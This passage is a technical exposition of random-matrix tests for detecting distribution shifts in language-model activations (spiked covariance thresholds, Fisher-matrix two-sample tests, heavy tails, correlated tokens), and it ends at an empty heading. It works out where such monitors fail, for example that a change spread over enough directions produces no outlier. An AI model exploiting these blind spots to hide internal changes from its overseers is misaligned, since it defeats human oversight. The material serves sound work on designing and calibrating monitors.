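Baik, Ben Arous and Péché wrote that they had no intuitive reason for the critical value. Johnstone's survey adds that it is "buried deep inside the bulk", since 1.707 is well below 2.914. The proofs in Bai and Yao's *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model* (2008) use an identity that helps explain the critical value.

Choose coordinates so that v is the first axis. Let S₁₁ be the sample variance along v, S₂₁ the vector of chance covariances between v and the other axes, S₁₂ its transpose, and S₂₂ the sample covariance of the other axes. A number λ above the noise spectrum is an eigenvalue of S exactly when

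λ = S₁₁ + S₁₂(λI − S₂₂)⁻¹S₂₁.

The first term is close to ℓ. The second is the extra variance that the top eigenvector gains by tilting away from v, towards noise directions that happen to correlate with it in this sample. For large p and n the condition becomes

λ = ℓ(1 + γ × the average of x/(λ − x) over the noise eigenvalues x).

As λ decreases towards the edge, the average grows because some noise eigenvalues are then very close to λ. But it stays finite because so few eigenvalues are near the edge, and its greatest value is 1/√γ. The right-hand side therefore never exceeds ℓ(1 + √γ). If ℓ is less than 1 + √γ, this bound is below the edge, so no λ above the edge satisfies the equation and there is no outlier.

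### A correlated background

The edge recipe also gives the detection threshold when the background variances are unequal. With all background variances equal to 1, the recipe's function is z(s) = s(1 + γ/(s − 1)), which is the outlier formula with s in place of ℓ. The threshold 1 + √γ is the point where its slope z′ reaches zero. Bai and Yao proved that, for a general background, a spike ℓ produces an outlier at z(ℓ) if z′(ℓ) is positive, and otherwise its sample eigenvalue lies at an edge or inside the bulk.

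In the paired-feature example, where half the population variances are 1 and half are 4, z′ is positive for variances above about 6.01. A new direction with variance 8 produces an outlier at 10.29, above the edge at 9.30. A new direction with variance 5 produces no outlier, even though it varies more than any direction in the background.

Bai and Yao simulated a harder case with γ = 0.3 and 600 background directions, a third each with variance 1, 4 and 10. They added nine directions, three with variance 15 and two each with variances 6, 2 and 0.5. The bulk of the sample eigenvalues occupies two intervals, from 0.32 to 1.37 and from 1.67 to 18.00. The directions with variance 15 produce outliers near 18.65, less than 4% above the upper edge. Those with variance 2 produce outliers near 1.55, in the gap between the intervals, and those with variance 0.5 produce outliers near 0.29, just below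 the bulk. The eigenvalues for variance 6 stay within the bulk. A test of the largest eigenvalue would respond only to the three directions with variance 15.

The example also shows how much a change can do without moving the upper edge. A direction whose variance rose from 1 to 6 would have six times its former variance, and its eigenvalue would still be lost among those of ordinary directions. Rescaling the activations with the reference covariance would reduce this problem. (*Asymptotic properties of Principal Component Analysis and shrinkage-bias adjustment* (2016) gives consistent estimators for the angle between sample and population eigenvectors when the background is correlated.)

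### Spreading a change over several directions

Suppose unfamiliar inputs add a total variance of τ, divided equally among r directions. Each direction then has variance 1 + τ/r, and outliers appear only if τ/r > √γ, or

r < τ/√γ.

*The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment* (Gupta, 2026) derives this rule for fine-tuning changes to a model's weights, and the same mathematics applies to activations. If the total added variance is τ = 4 and γ = 0.5, the critical number of directions is 5.66. Putting all 4 units into one direction produces an outlier at 5.63. Splitting them equally between two directions produces outliers at 3.75. With five directions, each gets 0.8, just above the 0.707 needed, and the outliers are at 2.925. With six, each gets only 0.667, so there are no outliers even though the total added variance is the same.

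Theory predicts that the five-direction case produces outliers, but in the standing example they are only 0.005 above the alarm level. Gupta is too optimistic about such cases because he assumes that the gap above the edge is proportional to the excess over the threshold. That would make an excess of order p^{−2/3} detectable, or about 0.004 at p = 4,096. The gap actually grows as the square of the excess, so the smallest detectable excess is of order p^{−1/3}, or about 0.06.

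Spreading a change across directions hides it only when the total added variance is fixed and the number of directions is small compared with p. At γ = 0.5, an extra variance of 0.6 in one direction leaves no outlier. If p = 4,096 and 410 directions, about a tenth of them, each gain 0.6, the background changes and the edge recipe gives a new edge of 3.29. The largest eigenvalue would then be far above the alarm level, even though no single direction stands out.

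### Shifts of the mean and losses of variance

Subtracting the window's own mean cancels a shift that adds the same vector δ to every activation. If the reference mean is subtracted instead, the shift adds δδᵀ to the matrix, which has the same effect as an extra variance of |δ|² along δ. Gupta's argument for a fixed signal of this form gives the usual threshold, |δ|² > √γ. At γ = 0.5, the shift must be longer than 0.84, compared with a typical activation vector length of 64.

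If only a fraction f of the inputs are shifted by a vector δ, mixing shifted and unshifted inputs adds variance f(1 − f)|δ|², which remains after subtracting the window's mean. If half the inputs are shifted by a vector of length 2, the added variance is 1, and λ₁ moves to about 3.00.

When the whole window shifts, comparing means is much more sensitive than the spectral test. In pure noise with p = 4,096 and n = 8,192, the squared distance between the window's mean and the reference mean averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.011. If the reference mean is known precisely, a 5% test on this distance detects a shift with |δ|² = 0.04 more than 90% of the time. The spectral test detects a shift only when |δ|² exceeds 0.7. A monitor that relies on the covariance should therefore test the mean separately.

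A loss of variance never moves the upper edge, and even a test of the smallest eigenvalue detects only severe losses. Baik and Silverstein showed that a small population eigenvalue produces an outlier below the noise spectrum only if it is less than 1 − √γ. At γ = 0.5, a direction must therefore lose more than 71% of its variance. When p is at least as large as n, small population eigenvalues have no effect on the limits of the sample eigenvalues, so a direction can lose all its variance without producing an outlier at either end.

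### Tests that use all the eigenvalues

Some earlier work described the threshold as a fundamental limit on detection from sample eigenvalues. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, call this "overly pessimistic". They studied Gaussian data with one spike and otherwise equal variances, and worked out the highest detection rate that any test based on the eigenvalues can achieve below the threshold. With a false-alarm rate α and known noise variance, it is

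1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − √(−½ ln(1 − (ℓ − 1)²/γ))),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For tests of the largest eigenvalue, by contrast, the limiting detection rate is exactly α. Such a test goes off no more often after the change than before it.

Their formulas give these detection rates at γ = 0.5 and α = 5%. The Ledoit-Wolf test in the table, a standard test, sums the squared deviations of all the eigenvalues from 1, with a correction for sampling error.

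| ℓ | Largest eigenvalue | Ledoit-Wolf | Best possible, noise variance known | Best possible, noise variance unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 8% | 15% | 9% |
| 1.7 | 5% | 12% | 40% | 33% |

A likelihood-ratio test, which compares the probability of the observed eigenvalues with and without a spike, comes close to the best possible rate. But the rates stay at these levels as p and n grow together, so larger windows help only if they reduce γ. The gains are worthwhile mainly just below the threshold.

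They are also fragile, because they rely on small displacements across the whole spectrum. In the standing example, the sum of the eigenvalues in pure noise averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of 1, and a spike of 1.5 raises that average by 0.5. An error of 0.1% in the assumed noise variance changes the expected sum by 4, eight times as much as the spike does. Onatski and colleagues' second version, for unknown noise variance, avoids this error by using only the ratios of the eigenvalues to their sum, but it still assumes all the background variances are equal.

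## Testing live activations against a reference sample

Every test so far needs to know how variance is spread across directions when nothing is wrong. A monitoring team rarely knows this, but it does have activations from validation and can compare the live window with them directly. Let S₁ be the sample covariance of n₁ live vectors and S₂ that of n₂ reference vectors. The two-sample test computes the largest eigenvalue λ₁ of

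F = S₂⁻¹S₁,

which statisticians call a Fisher matrix or F matrix, and raises an alarm if λ₁ is too large.

An eigenvector v of F with eigenvalue λ satisfies S₁v = λS₂v. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ and rearranging gives

λ = (vᵀS₁v) / (vᵀS₂v),

which is the live variance along v divided by the reference variance along v. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest such ratio that any direction can show. If nothing has changed, the true ratio is 1 in every direction, whatever the covariance.

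### Why a shared covariance cancels

Suppose that each activation vector is Σ^{1/2}u, as in the Bai-Silverstein model, where the entries of u are independent with variance 1. Under the "no change" null, both samples have the same Σ. Let T₁ and T₂ be the sample covariances of the vectors u before Σ^{1/2} mixes them. Then

S₁ = Σ^{1/2} T₁ Σ^{1/2} and S₂⁻¹ = Σ^{−1/2} T₂⁻¹ Σ^{−1/2}.

In the product S₂⁻¹S₁, a factor Σ^{−1/2} meets a factor Σ^{1/2} in the middle, and the two cancel:

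F = Σ^{−1/2} (T₂⁻¹T₁) Σ^{1/2}.

The two outer factors only change the coordinate system, which does not affect eigenvalues. So F has exactly the same eigenvalues as T₂⁻¹T₁, a matrix built from uncorrelated noise of equal variance. This holds at every sample size.

Correlated features therefore cause no false alarms by themselves. In the paired-feature example, correlation moved the one-sample edge from 7.29 to 9.30, but it has no effect on the eigenvalues of F. The same goes for a direction that holds over 90% of the variance, as in Pythia-160M, provided that it holds the same variance in both samples. (Dependence between tokens is a different problem, and F does not remove it.)

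Using F also changes which shifts are easy to detect, because only relative changes in variance matter. Let a be the factor by which the true variance along a direction has changed. Two extra units of variance give a = 3 in a direction where the reference variance is 1, but only a = 1.5 where it is 4. The rise from 1 to 6 in Bai and Yao's example, which did not produce an eigenvalue outside the bulk, gives a = 6 here. The ratios also show when a large variance has moved from one direction to another, which the ordinary spectrum cannot show.

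### What a finite reference costs

Let γ₁ = p/n₁ and γ₂ = p/n₂, and define

h = √(γ₁ + γ₂ − γ₁γ₂).

Wang and Yao (2015), in *Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application*, worked out how the largest eigenvalue behaves when the variance changes along a few directions. Their result covers non-Gaussian data and requires more reference vectors than dimensions. With no change, the upper edge of the spectrum of F is

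((1 + h)/(1 − γ₂))².

If the variance along one direction grows by a factor a, then:

- if a ≤ (1 + h)/(1 − γ₂), λ₁ converges to the edge;
- if a is larger, λ₁ converges to a(a − 1 + γ₁)/(a(1 − γ₂) − 1), which lies above the edge.

As the reference grows without limit, γ₂ goes to 0 and these become the one-sample formulas. Nadakuditi and Silverstein (2009), in *Fundamental limit of sample generalized eigenvalue based detection of signals in noise*, had already found the threshold for Gaussian data. They were thinking of radar and sonar, where engineers can often record the noise on its own. Their formula looks different but gives the same value, 3.73, at γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.5.

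The table shows the cost for a live window of 8,192 vectors with p = 4,096, so that γ₁ = 0.5.

| Reference vectors, n₂ | γ₂ | Edge | Smallest detectable increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance known exactly | 0 | 2.91 | 1.71 times |
| 409,600 | 0.01 | 2.99 | 1.73 times |
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 3.74 | 1.94 times |
| 16,384 | 0.25 | 5.70 | 2.39 times |
| 8,192 | 0.5 | 13.93 | 3.73 times |
| 5,120 | 0.8 | 94.93 | 9.74 times |

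A reference sample with ten times as many vectors as the activations have dimensions raises the edge only a little, but one with twice as many raises it a great deal. The edge rises because the test inverts the reference covariance matrix, and inversion magnifies errors in the smallest eigenvalues, as it does in the Mahalanobis distance. With 8,192 reference vectors, the edge would still be at 11.66 even with unlimited live data.

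Rearranging the threshold gives a simpler rule for choosing sample sizes. An increase by a factor a produces an outlier only if

p/n₁ + a²p/n₂ < (a − 1)².

Error in the reference counts a² times as much as error in the live window. For p = 4,096 the rule gives these minimum sizes:

| Increase in variance | Live vectors, if the reference is exact | Reference vectors, if live data are unlimited | Vectors in each, if both samples are the same size |
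|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 409,600 | 495,616 | 905,216 |
| 50% | 16,384 | 36,864 | 53,248 |
| Doubled | 4,096 | 16,384 | 20,480 |
| Four times | 455 | 7,282 | 7,737 |

The middle column gives a hard limit. A team that saved only 16,384 vectors at validation can never detect a doubling of variance along one direction with this test, however long it watches the live system. The team collects the reference once, before deployment, so enlarging it doesn't delay alarms the way a longer live window does. To detect a 50% increase in variance, a team with 40,960 reference vectors needs more than 163,840 live vectors, while a team with 409,600 reference vectors needs only about 18,000.

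Recording more coordinates can also hide a change. If the numbers of samples stay fixed, extra dimensions raise both γ₁ and γ₂, which raises the threshold. Nadakuditi and Silverstein make this point about adding sensors to an array.

### The alarm level

Han, Pan and Zhang (2015), in *The Tracy-Widom law for the Largest Eigenvalue of F Type Matrix*, proved that λ₁ follows the Tracy-Widom law of order 1 under the null hypothesis, after centring and scaling. Johnstone had proved it for Gaussian data with an even number of dimensions. When n₂ exceeds p, define two angles by

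sin²α = (p − ½)/(n₁ + n₂ − 1) and sin²β = (n₁ − ½)/(n₁ + n₂ − 1).

The centre and scale are then

μ = (n₂/n₁) tan²(α + β)

σ_F = μ [16 / ((n₁ + n₂ − 1)² sin 2α sin 2β sin²(2α + 2β))]^{1/3}.

The theorem assumes that:

- the two samples are independent of each other;
- after the shared covariance cancels, all the entries are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and bounded moments of every order;
- p, n₁ and n₂ grow in proportion.

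The two-sample threshold depends only on sample sizes, so an operator can calculate it before collecting any data. Unlike the one-sample threshold for correlated features, it doesn't require an estimate of H or a limit on the largest population eigenvalue.

With 8,192 live and 40,960 reference vectors, the 5% alarm level is 3.754, just above the edge at 3.745. A direction whose variance has grown 2.5 times gives an outlier centred at 4.00, with a standard deviation of 0.04 under Wang and Yao's formula for Gaussian data, so the test almost never misses it. With only 8,192 reference vectors, the alarm level rises to 14.02. A fourfold increase in variance is above the theoretical threshold, but its outlier is centred at 14.00, so the test would miss it about half the time. A fivefold increase gives an outlier centred at 15.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the test detects it reliably.

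### How the test performs in simulation

Han and colleagues estimated the false-alarm rate by simulating 10,000 pairs of samples per setting. For Gaussian data, they started with 5 dimensions, 40 reference vectors and 10 live ones, then multiplied all three by two, three and four. At a nominal rate of 5%, the test gave false alarms 4.4% to 4.8% of the time. For uniformly distributed entries, with sizes starting at 30 dimensions, 80 reference vectors and 40 live ones, the rate was 2.8% to 4.0%, so the test was somewhat too cautious.

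Another experiment increased the variance along one direction and counted alarms. In the Gaussian runs, an increase half as large as the critical one set off the test 6% to 7% of the time, and larger samples did not raise that rate. At four times the critical increase, the detection rate rose from 63% at the smallest sample size to 96% at the largest. Both results match the theory. In the uniform-data runs, however, the alarm rate at half the critical increase climbed from 23% to 47% with larger samples, which does not fit the theory and which the paper does not explain.

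Wang and Yao tested a harder task, counting how many new directions of variance the live data contained. They added three directions, one with 11 times its reference variance and two with 6 times, where the threshold for detection was 3.55 times. They always used twice as many reference vectors and five times as many live vectors as dimensions, and counted the eigenvalues above a cutoff set slightly higher than the edge. With unequal noise variances, they found all three directions in 38% of 1,000 runs with 50 dimensions and 94% with 250 dimensions. When every pair of features instead had a correlation of 0.1, they found all three in 51% and 97% of runs.

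Nearly all the errors were missed directions, and the count was too high in at most 2.2% of runs. The theory puts the two weaker outliers at 15.6, above the edge of 12.6, but at p = 50 a single outlier there has a standard deviation of about 3. A direction above the threshold can therefore still be missed in a small problem.

A test can also use all the eigenvalues of F, as the likelihood-ratio test does. Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance Principle and CLT for the Spiked Eigenvalues of Large-Dimensional Fisher Matrices*, compared the two approaches on a regression problem that leads to the same matrix. The largest-eigenvalue test gave false alarms in 3.0% to 5.8% of runs at a nominal 5%, and it usually detected the change more often than a corrected likelihood-ratio test. With p = 100, γ₁ = 2 and γ₂ = 0.8, it detected the change in 99.8% of runs, compared with 68% for the likelihood-ratio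 test. The likelihood-ratio test did better with p = 50, γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 0.8, detecting the change in 39% of runs compared with 28%. But the simulated change affected a single direction, which favours the largest-eigenvalue test.

### Swapping the samples to find lost variance

The largest eigenvalue of F cannot show that a direction has lost variance, but swapping the two samples gives a test that can. The eigenvalues of S₁⁻¹S₂ are the reciprocals of those of F, so a direction that has lost variance gives a large ratio. The same Tracy-Widom result gives the alarm threshold, with n₁ and n₂ swapped. If an operator runs each test at a 2.5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate is at most 5%.

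The swapped test detects a loss if the live variance falls below a fraction

(1 − γ₁)/(1 + h)

of the reference variance, which is Wang and Yao's lower threshold in a simpler form. With 8,192 vectors in each sample, a direction must lose 73% of its variance, barely more than the 71% needed with an exact reference. A poor reference, which more than doubles the threshold for gains, therefore does almost no harm here. The swapped test inverts the live covariance, so the length of the live window is what matters. With 40,960 reference vectors, detecting a doubling takes about 6,830 live vectors, while detecting a halving takes about 18,200. As in the one-sample case, a live window with no more vectors than dimensions cannot reveal any loss along a single direction.

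Wang and Yao used simulations to test the theory for directions that lose variance, with 200 dimensions, 1,000 live vectors and 400 reference vectors. For these sizes, the theory predicts that the bulk of the eigenvalues of F lies between 0.20 and 12.6. Directions that keep only a fifth and a tenth of their variance should produce eigenvalues near 0.13 and 0.07, below the bulk, and the simulated distributions were close to those predictions.

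### A reference that is too small or nearly singular

When n₂ is smaller than p, the reference has no variance in some directions, and S₂ has no inverse. The same happens with a larger reference if one coordinate is zero in every vector. Classical tests also fail with too few vectors, as *Covariance matrix testing in high dimension using random projections* (2020) explains.

One remedy is to compare the live window with the pooled data. Johnstone writes the two-sample problem as det[x(A + B) − A] = 0, with A = n₁S₁ and B = n₂S₂ here. Each root x is the live window's share of the pooled sum of squares along some direction. If n₂ is less than p, p − n₂ roots equal 1 because the reference has no variance in the corresponding directions. Han and colleagues set these aside and proved that the largest remaining root leads to the same Tracy-Widom law. Their result requires n₁ + n₂ to exceed p by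 a fixed proportion and the live entries to match a Gaussian in their first three moments.

This version gave false alarms 4.7% to 5.1% of the time in simulations with 30 dimensions, 20 reference vectors and 25 live ones, and with multiples of those sizes. The evidence on detection is weaker because Han and colleagues altered half of all the coordinates, having no simple way to construct a change in one direction that should be detectable under the theory. The detection rate for their largest alteration rose from 22% to 95% as the sizes quadrupled, which is encouraging for broad changes but doesn't show that the test can detect narrow ones.

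Small but non-zero eigenvalues need some care. If a direction has a true variance of 0.000001 in both samples, it cancels like any other. But if the live variance there rises to 0.00001, the ratio is 10 and the test may raise an alarm over a change that hardly affects the activations, or over rounding error. Li (2025), in *Ridge-Regularized Largest Root Test For High-Dimensional General Linear Hypotheses*, limits this effect by adding a constant κ to every eigenvalue of the reference covariance:

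F_κ = S₁(S₂ + κI)⁻¹.

This matrix exists even when n₂ is smaller than p, and its largest eigenvalue also follows the Tracy-Widom law. However, the shared covariance Σ no longer cancels, because factoring Σ^{1/2} out of both sides of S₂ + κI leaves T₂ + κΣ⁻¹. Li therefore has to estimate the centre and scale from the eigenvalues of S₂. The proof also assumes that no population eigenvalue stands apart from the rest, so it does not cover activations with the dominant directions found in language models.

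Adding κ also reduces sensitivity in low-variance directions. For example, if κ = 0.5 and a direction's variance rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the true ratio is 10, but the regularized ratio is 0.1/0.51, or about 0.2. An unchanged direction of variance 1 has a regularized ratio of 0.67, so the tenfold increase would not stand out.

### Projecting onto fewer directions

Another approach is to keep only k directions and run the ordinary test on those. With k = 256 and 8,192 vectors in each sample, the smallest detectable increase falls from 3.73 times to 1.29 times. The operator must choose the directions without using either sample under test, because otherwise the null distribution changes. The operator could use a third sample from validation instead.

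Choosing the directions is difficult. Projecting onto the leading principal components of the reference keeps the directions in which ordinary inputs vary most, but it can miss variance that an unfamiliar input adds elsewhere. Random directions avoid this bias but capture only part of any change. If all the reference variances are 1, a random set of 256 directions out of 4,096 captures about a sixteenth of the variance added along one direction. The shift must then add about 4.6 units of variance to be detectable, compared with 2.7 in the full test. Random projection makes the test possible when the reference is too small for the full test, but when the full test would work, reducing the dimension this far makes the test less sensitive.

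### Tests that avoid the inverse

Some two-sample tests avoid inversion by measuring the difference Σ₁ − Σ₂ instead of the ratio, usually through the sum of its squared entries. *A New Two-Sample Test for Covariance Matrices in High Dimensions* (2025) combines an estimate of this sum with the difference between the two leading eigenvalues, and detects a change if either is large enough. The sum would also detect a large variance moving to a new direction. The test assumes that both populations have a leading eigenvalue above the one-sample threshold, which suits language models better than Li's assumption. However, the test also requires finite eighth moments. *Two sample test for covariance matrices in ultra-high dimension* (Ding, Hu and Wang, 2023) handles dimensions far larger than both sample sizes by splitting the data and comparing selected eigenvalues across the parts.

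However, differences are not measured relative to the reference variance, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 contributes only 0.0081 to the sum of squares, while a rise from 50 to 51 contributes 1. A team that expects shifts in low-variance directions has good reason to keep the ratio and collect the larger reference sample it requires. If the change may be spread over many directions, the team can use all the ratios together. *Application of Random Matrix Theory in High-Dimensional Statistics* (2024) describes such a statistic, which Ryan and Killick designed to find when a covariance changed. Its null distribution does not depend on the shared covariance. Replacing each covariance with its inverse leaves the statistic unchanged, so it responds to losses of variance as well as gains.

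## What heavy tails and dependent tokens do to the edge

The two-sample test cancels the shared covariance, but it assumes that each vector mixes independent numbers with moderate tails and that the vectors are independent. Activations can break these assumptions in three ways. A coordinate may occasionally take an enormous value, some vectors may be much longer than others, and neighbouring tokens may have similar vectors. Any of these can push an eigenvalue past the edge even when the distribution hasn't shifted. The examples below use noise of variance 1 in every direction with p = 4,096 and n = 8,192, where the edge is 2.914 and the 5% alarm level is 2.920.

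### One very large entry

Suppose that one coordinate of one vector has the value a. This single entry raises the sample variance of its coordinate from about 1 to 1 + a²/n. The effect on the largest eigenvalue is the same as if the coordinate had that variance in the whole population, so the spike threshold applies. The entry produces an outlier if a²/n > √γ, or

a > (pn)^{1/4}.

In the example this is 76 standard deviations. An entry of 100 standard deviations puts the largest eigenvalue at 3.13.

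Gaussian data never produce such an entry, but a heavier-tailed distribution might, because the window has 33.6 million entries. The expected number of entries beyond the threshold s = (pn)^{1/4} is pn × P(|x| ≥ s), or s⁴P(|x| ≥ s). Ding and Yang (2016), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality*, proved that for independent entries and a diagonal population covariance with a regular edge, the Tracy-Widom law holds if and only if s⁴P(|x| ≥ s) tends to 0 as s grows. If it does not, λ₁ exceeds any fixed level above the edge with a probability that does not vanish.

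Ding and Yang's condition is slightly weaker than a finite fourth moment. They give a distribution with an infinite fourth moment for which the Tracy-Widom law still holds, although λ₁ does not converge to the edge with probability one. That convergence fails because large entries can appear infinitely often over an endless sequence of growing windows, even as they become rarer. The weaker condition is the relevant one for the false-alarm rate in a single large window.

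Student's t distribution shows how this works in practice. It looks like a Gaussian in the middle but has power-law tails, which get heavier as its "degrees of freedom" decrease. After scaling to variance 1, the expected numbers are:

| Degrees of freedom | Expected entries beyond 76 standard deviations | As p and n grow together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | falls to 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | stays at 1.5 |
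| 3 | 32 | grows without limit |

With 5 degrees of freedom, the Tracy-Widom law holds in the limit, but about 7% of windows contain an entry beyond the threshold. That alone is enough to invalidate a test's nominal 5% false-alarm rate. Larger windows help slowly, because p and n must both quadruple to halve the expected number of these entries.

With 4 degrees of freedom, about 78% of windows contain at least one such entry, however large the window. In the other 22%, λ₁ stays at the edge. *Staircase phase transitions for the extreme eigenvalues of heavy-tailed sample correlation matrices* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent proofs for this borderline case, in which the limiting distribution of λ₁ has a positive probability exactly at the edge.

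For still heavier tails, which fall off as a power between 0 and 4, the largest eigenvalue is close to the largest squared entry divided by n, the second follows the second-largest entry, and so on. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché (2007) proved this in *Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices*. These eigenvalues no longer repel one another as those of Gaussian noise do. With 3 degrees of freedom, the largest entry in the example is typically around 240 standard deviations, which puts λ₁ near 9. The top eigenvector then lies almost entirely along one coordinate, so an operator who looks at it can recognise this kind of false alarm.

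The ratio test has the same weakness. With 40,960 reference vectors, a live entry of about 88 standard deviations produces an outlier, because it raises the live variance in the numerator. (The lower edge is much sturdier. Li and colleagues cite a proof by Tikhomirov that the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of noise converges to it whenever the variance is finite, provided that γ is not 1.)

Other proofs relax different assumptions. Yin (2018), in *No eigenvalues outside the limiting support of the spectral distribution*, allowed each vector to mix any number of independent sources, even more than p, but required slightly more than six finite moments. This better describes a layer that encodes more features than it has coordinates. *Edge Universality for Inhomogeneous Random Matrices* (2025) gives a Tracy-Widom result for symmetric noise matrices with slightly more than twelve finite moments.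 It also includes a caveat: if the distribution of the entries changes with the matrix size N and their fourth moments reach the order of N^{1/3}, the edge needs a correction that depends on the distribution. For N = 4,096 that is about 16, the fourth moment of a coordinate that is ±4 on one token in 16 and zero on the rest. Sparse features may therefore affect the edge even when no value is extreme, though the result does not directly cover covariance matrices.

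### Vectors of unequal length

An entry of 76 also makes its vector longer. The typical squared length is 4,096, and the entry adds about 5,793, which makes the total 2.41 times the typical value. Only the length matters, so a vector of the same length has the same effect if the excess is spread over all its coordinates.

To see why, recall that S has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the n × n matrix of inner products between data vectors, divided by n. In that matrix the vectors play the part of variables and the coordinates play the part of observations. A vector whose squared length is r times the typical one is then a variable with variance r. The aspect ratio becomes n/p = 1/γ, so the spike threshold becomes

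r > 1 + 1/√γ,

and above it the outlier lies at r(γ + 1/(r − 1)). At γ = 0.5 a vector only has to be 55% longer than the rest to escape from the bulk, and one three times as long (r = 9) gives an eigenvalue of 5.6. Short windows are more easily upset:

| Vectors in window, n | Single entry that escapes, in standard deviations | Squared length that escapes, relative to typical | Length, relative to typical |
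|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| 2,048 | 54 | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| 8,192 | 76 | 2.41 | 1.55 |
| 65,536 | 128 | 5 | 2.24 |
| 409,600 | 202 | 11 | 3.32 |

The usual model for vectors of varying length is elliptical data, in which each vector is

x = ξΣ^{1/2}u,

where u is a uniformly random direction and ξ is a random scale drawn afresh for each vector. El Karoui (2009), in *Concentration of measure and spectra of random matrices*, explains its appeal in finance. In a crash many stocks fall on the same day, which a single small ξ or a set of independent heavy-tailed entries cannot produce, but a single large ξ can. The same distinction applies to a token that makes hundreds of coordinates large at once.

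El Karoui showed that the Marchenko-Pastur equation fails for elliptical data. In standard random matrix models, the data vectors are nearly equal in length and nearly perpendicular to one another, so he advises plotting histograms of the lengths and angles before relying on the theory.

Even moderate differences in length move the edge. Suppose half of the vectors have squared scale 0.5 and half have 1.5, so the average variance is still 1. No single vector is long enough to produce an outlier eigenvalue by itself. But applying the edge recipe to the matrix of inner products, with the squared scales in place of the population eigenvalues, gives an edge of 3.30 instead of 2.91, so a test that uses 2.91 would raise an alarm on every window.

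If the scales are drawn at random, the fluctuations change too, because the share of long vectors differs from window to window. This moves the edge with a standard deviation of 0.013, compared with 0.009 for the Tracy-Widom fluctuation around the edge. *Extreme eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices under generalized elliptical models with applications* (Ding, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the scales have an upper bound, the limiting distribution of λ₁ may be Tracy-Widom, Gaussian, a mixture of the two, or Weibull, depending on how often the scales come close to the bound, on p/n and on Σ.

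For scales without an upper bound, λ₁ grows without limit and tracks the largest squared scale in the window, whether the tails decay exponentially or as a power law. Ding and colleagues point out that a real spike in Σ must then also grow without limit to be detectable. This is worse than a high false-alarm rate, because raising the threshold to exclude long vectors also hides moderate changes.

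Wen and Zhou (2019), in *Tracy-Widom limit for the largest eigenvalue of high-dimensional covariance matrices*, proved the Tracy-Widom law for a wide class of elliptical distributions, but Ding and colleagues explain that earlier results of this kind relied on conditions that make the scales nearly constant. Chen and Lyu's theorem, which allows dependent coordinates but not unequal lengths, covers every log-concave distribution (one whose density has a concave logarithm). Dependence between coordinates therefore disturbs the edge less than variation in length does.

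### Tokens that resemble one another

The simplest form of dependence is repetition. If every vector in the window appears twice, the sample covariance equals that of the 4,096 distinct vectors, so the true aspect ratio is 1 instead of 0.5, and the edge is 4 instead of 2.91. About 270 eigenvalues then lie above the alarm level an operator would compute from n = 8,192.

Even a few repeats can produce an outlier, because k identical copies of a vector act like one vector with k times the squared length, which corresponds to r = k. At γ = 0.5, three copies of one vector among 8,192 produce an outlier eigenvalue of 3.00. A word that makes up 1% of the window contributes 82 identical embeddings and, if the embeddings are otherwise like noise, an eigenvalue of about 42. This supports the earlier explanation for the large eigenvalues of untrained language models.

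More gradual dependence calls for the separable model. Arrange the data as a p × n matrix with one column per token:

Y = Σ^{1/2} X B^{1/2}.

The entries of X are independent, Σ describes the covariance between coordinates, and the n × n matrix B describes the covariance between tokens. If B is diagonal, the tokens are independent and the diagonal entries are their squared scales, so the model also covers vectors of unequal length. If every vector appears twice, half of the eigenvalues of B are 2 and half are 0.

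Paul and Silverstein (2008), in *No eigenvalues outside the support of limiting empirical spectral distribution*, extended the Bai-Silverstein theorem, which rules out stray eigenvalues, to this model. The entries must still have a finite fourth moment, and the eigenvalues of B, like those of Σ, must stay bounded. The theorem assumes that B is diagonal, which is no restriction for Gaussian data because rotating X does not change its distribution.

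So an outlier beyond the correctly computed edge is still evidence of something unusual. But Paul and Silverstein did not have a general method for finding the edge. The separable spectrum comes from two coupled equations, which have no explicit inverse like the one Silverstein and Choi used. Couillet and Hachem (2014), in *Analysis of the limiting spectral measure of large random matrices*, fully described where the spectrum lies. They also showed that the density usually falls to zero as a square root at the edge, the behaviour that accompanies Tracy-Widom fluctuations.

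When Σ is the identity, the edge recipe works on B alone. Suppose that the correlation between neighbouring tokens is ρ, between tokens two apart ρ², and so on. For Gaussian data the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Edge predicted from effective sample size | True edge | Smallest detectable variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,192 | 2.91 | 2.91 | 1.71 |
| 0.2 | 7,562 | 3.01 | 3.08 | 1.78 |
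| 0.5 | 4,915 | 3.66 | 4.04 | 2.16 |
| 0.8 | 1,798 | 6.30 | 7.86 | 3.31 |

The effective sample size is the number of independent vectors that would give the same average error in the entries of S. It is n divided by the average squared eigenvalue of B, or n(1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²) here. Substituting it into the Marchenko-Pastur formula gives the right variance for the eigenvalues but puts the edge too low. The edge also depends on the largest eigenvalues of B, so no single corrected n gives both the variance and the edge correctly. Exact duplication is an exception, since the non-zero eigenvalues of B are then all equal.

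In the two-sample test, if every vector appears twice in both a live window of 8,192 and a reference of 40,960, the edge of F rises from 3.75 to 6.25.

The separable model requires the correlation between two tokens to be the same in every direction, which Paul and Silverstein describe as having no interaction between space and time. In text, a direction that encodes the language of a document might barely change over thousands of tokens, while one that encodes punctuation changes at almost every token. A single B cannot describe both, and the slow directions will have far fewer independent observations than the average direction.

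### What the remedies restore and what they cost

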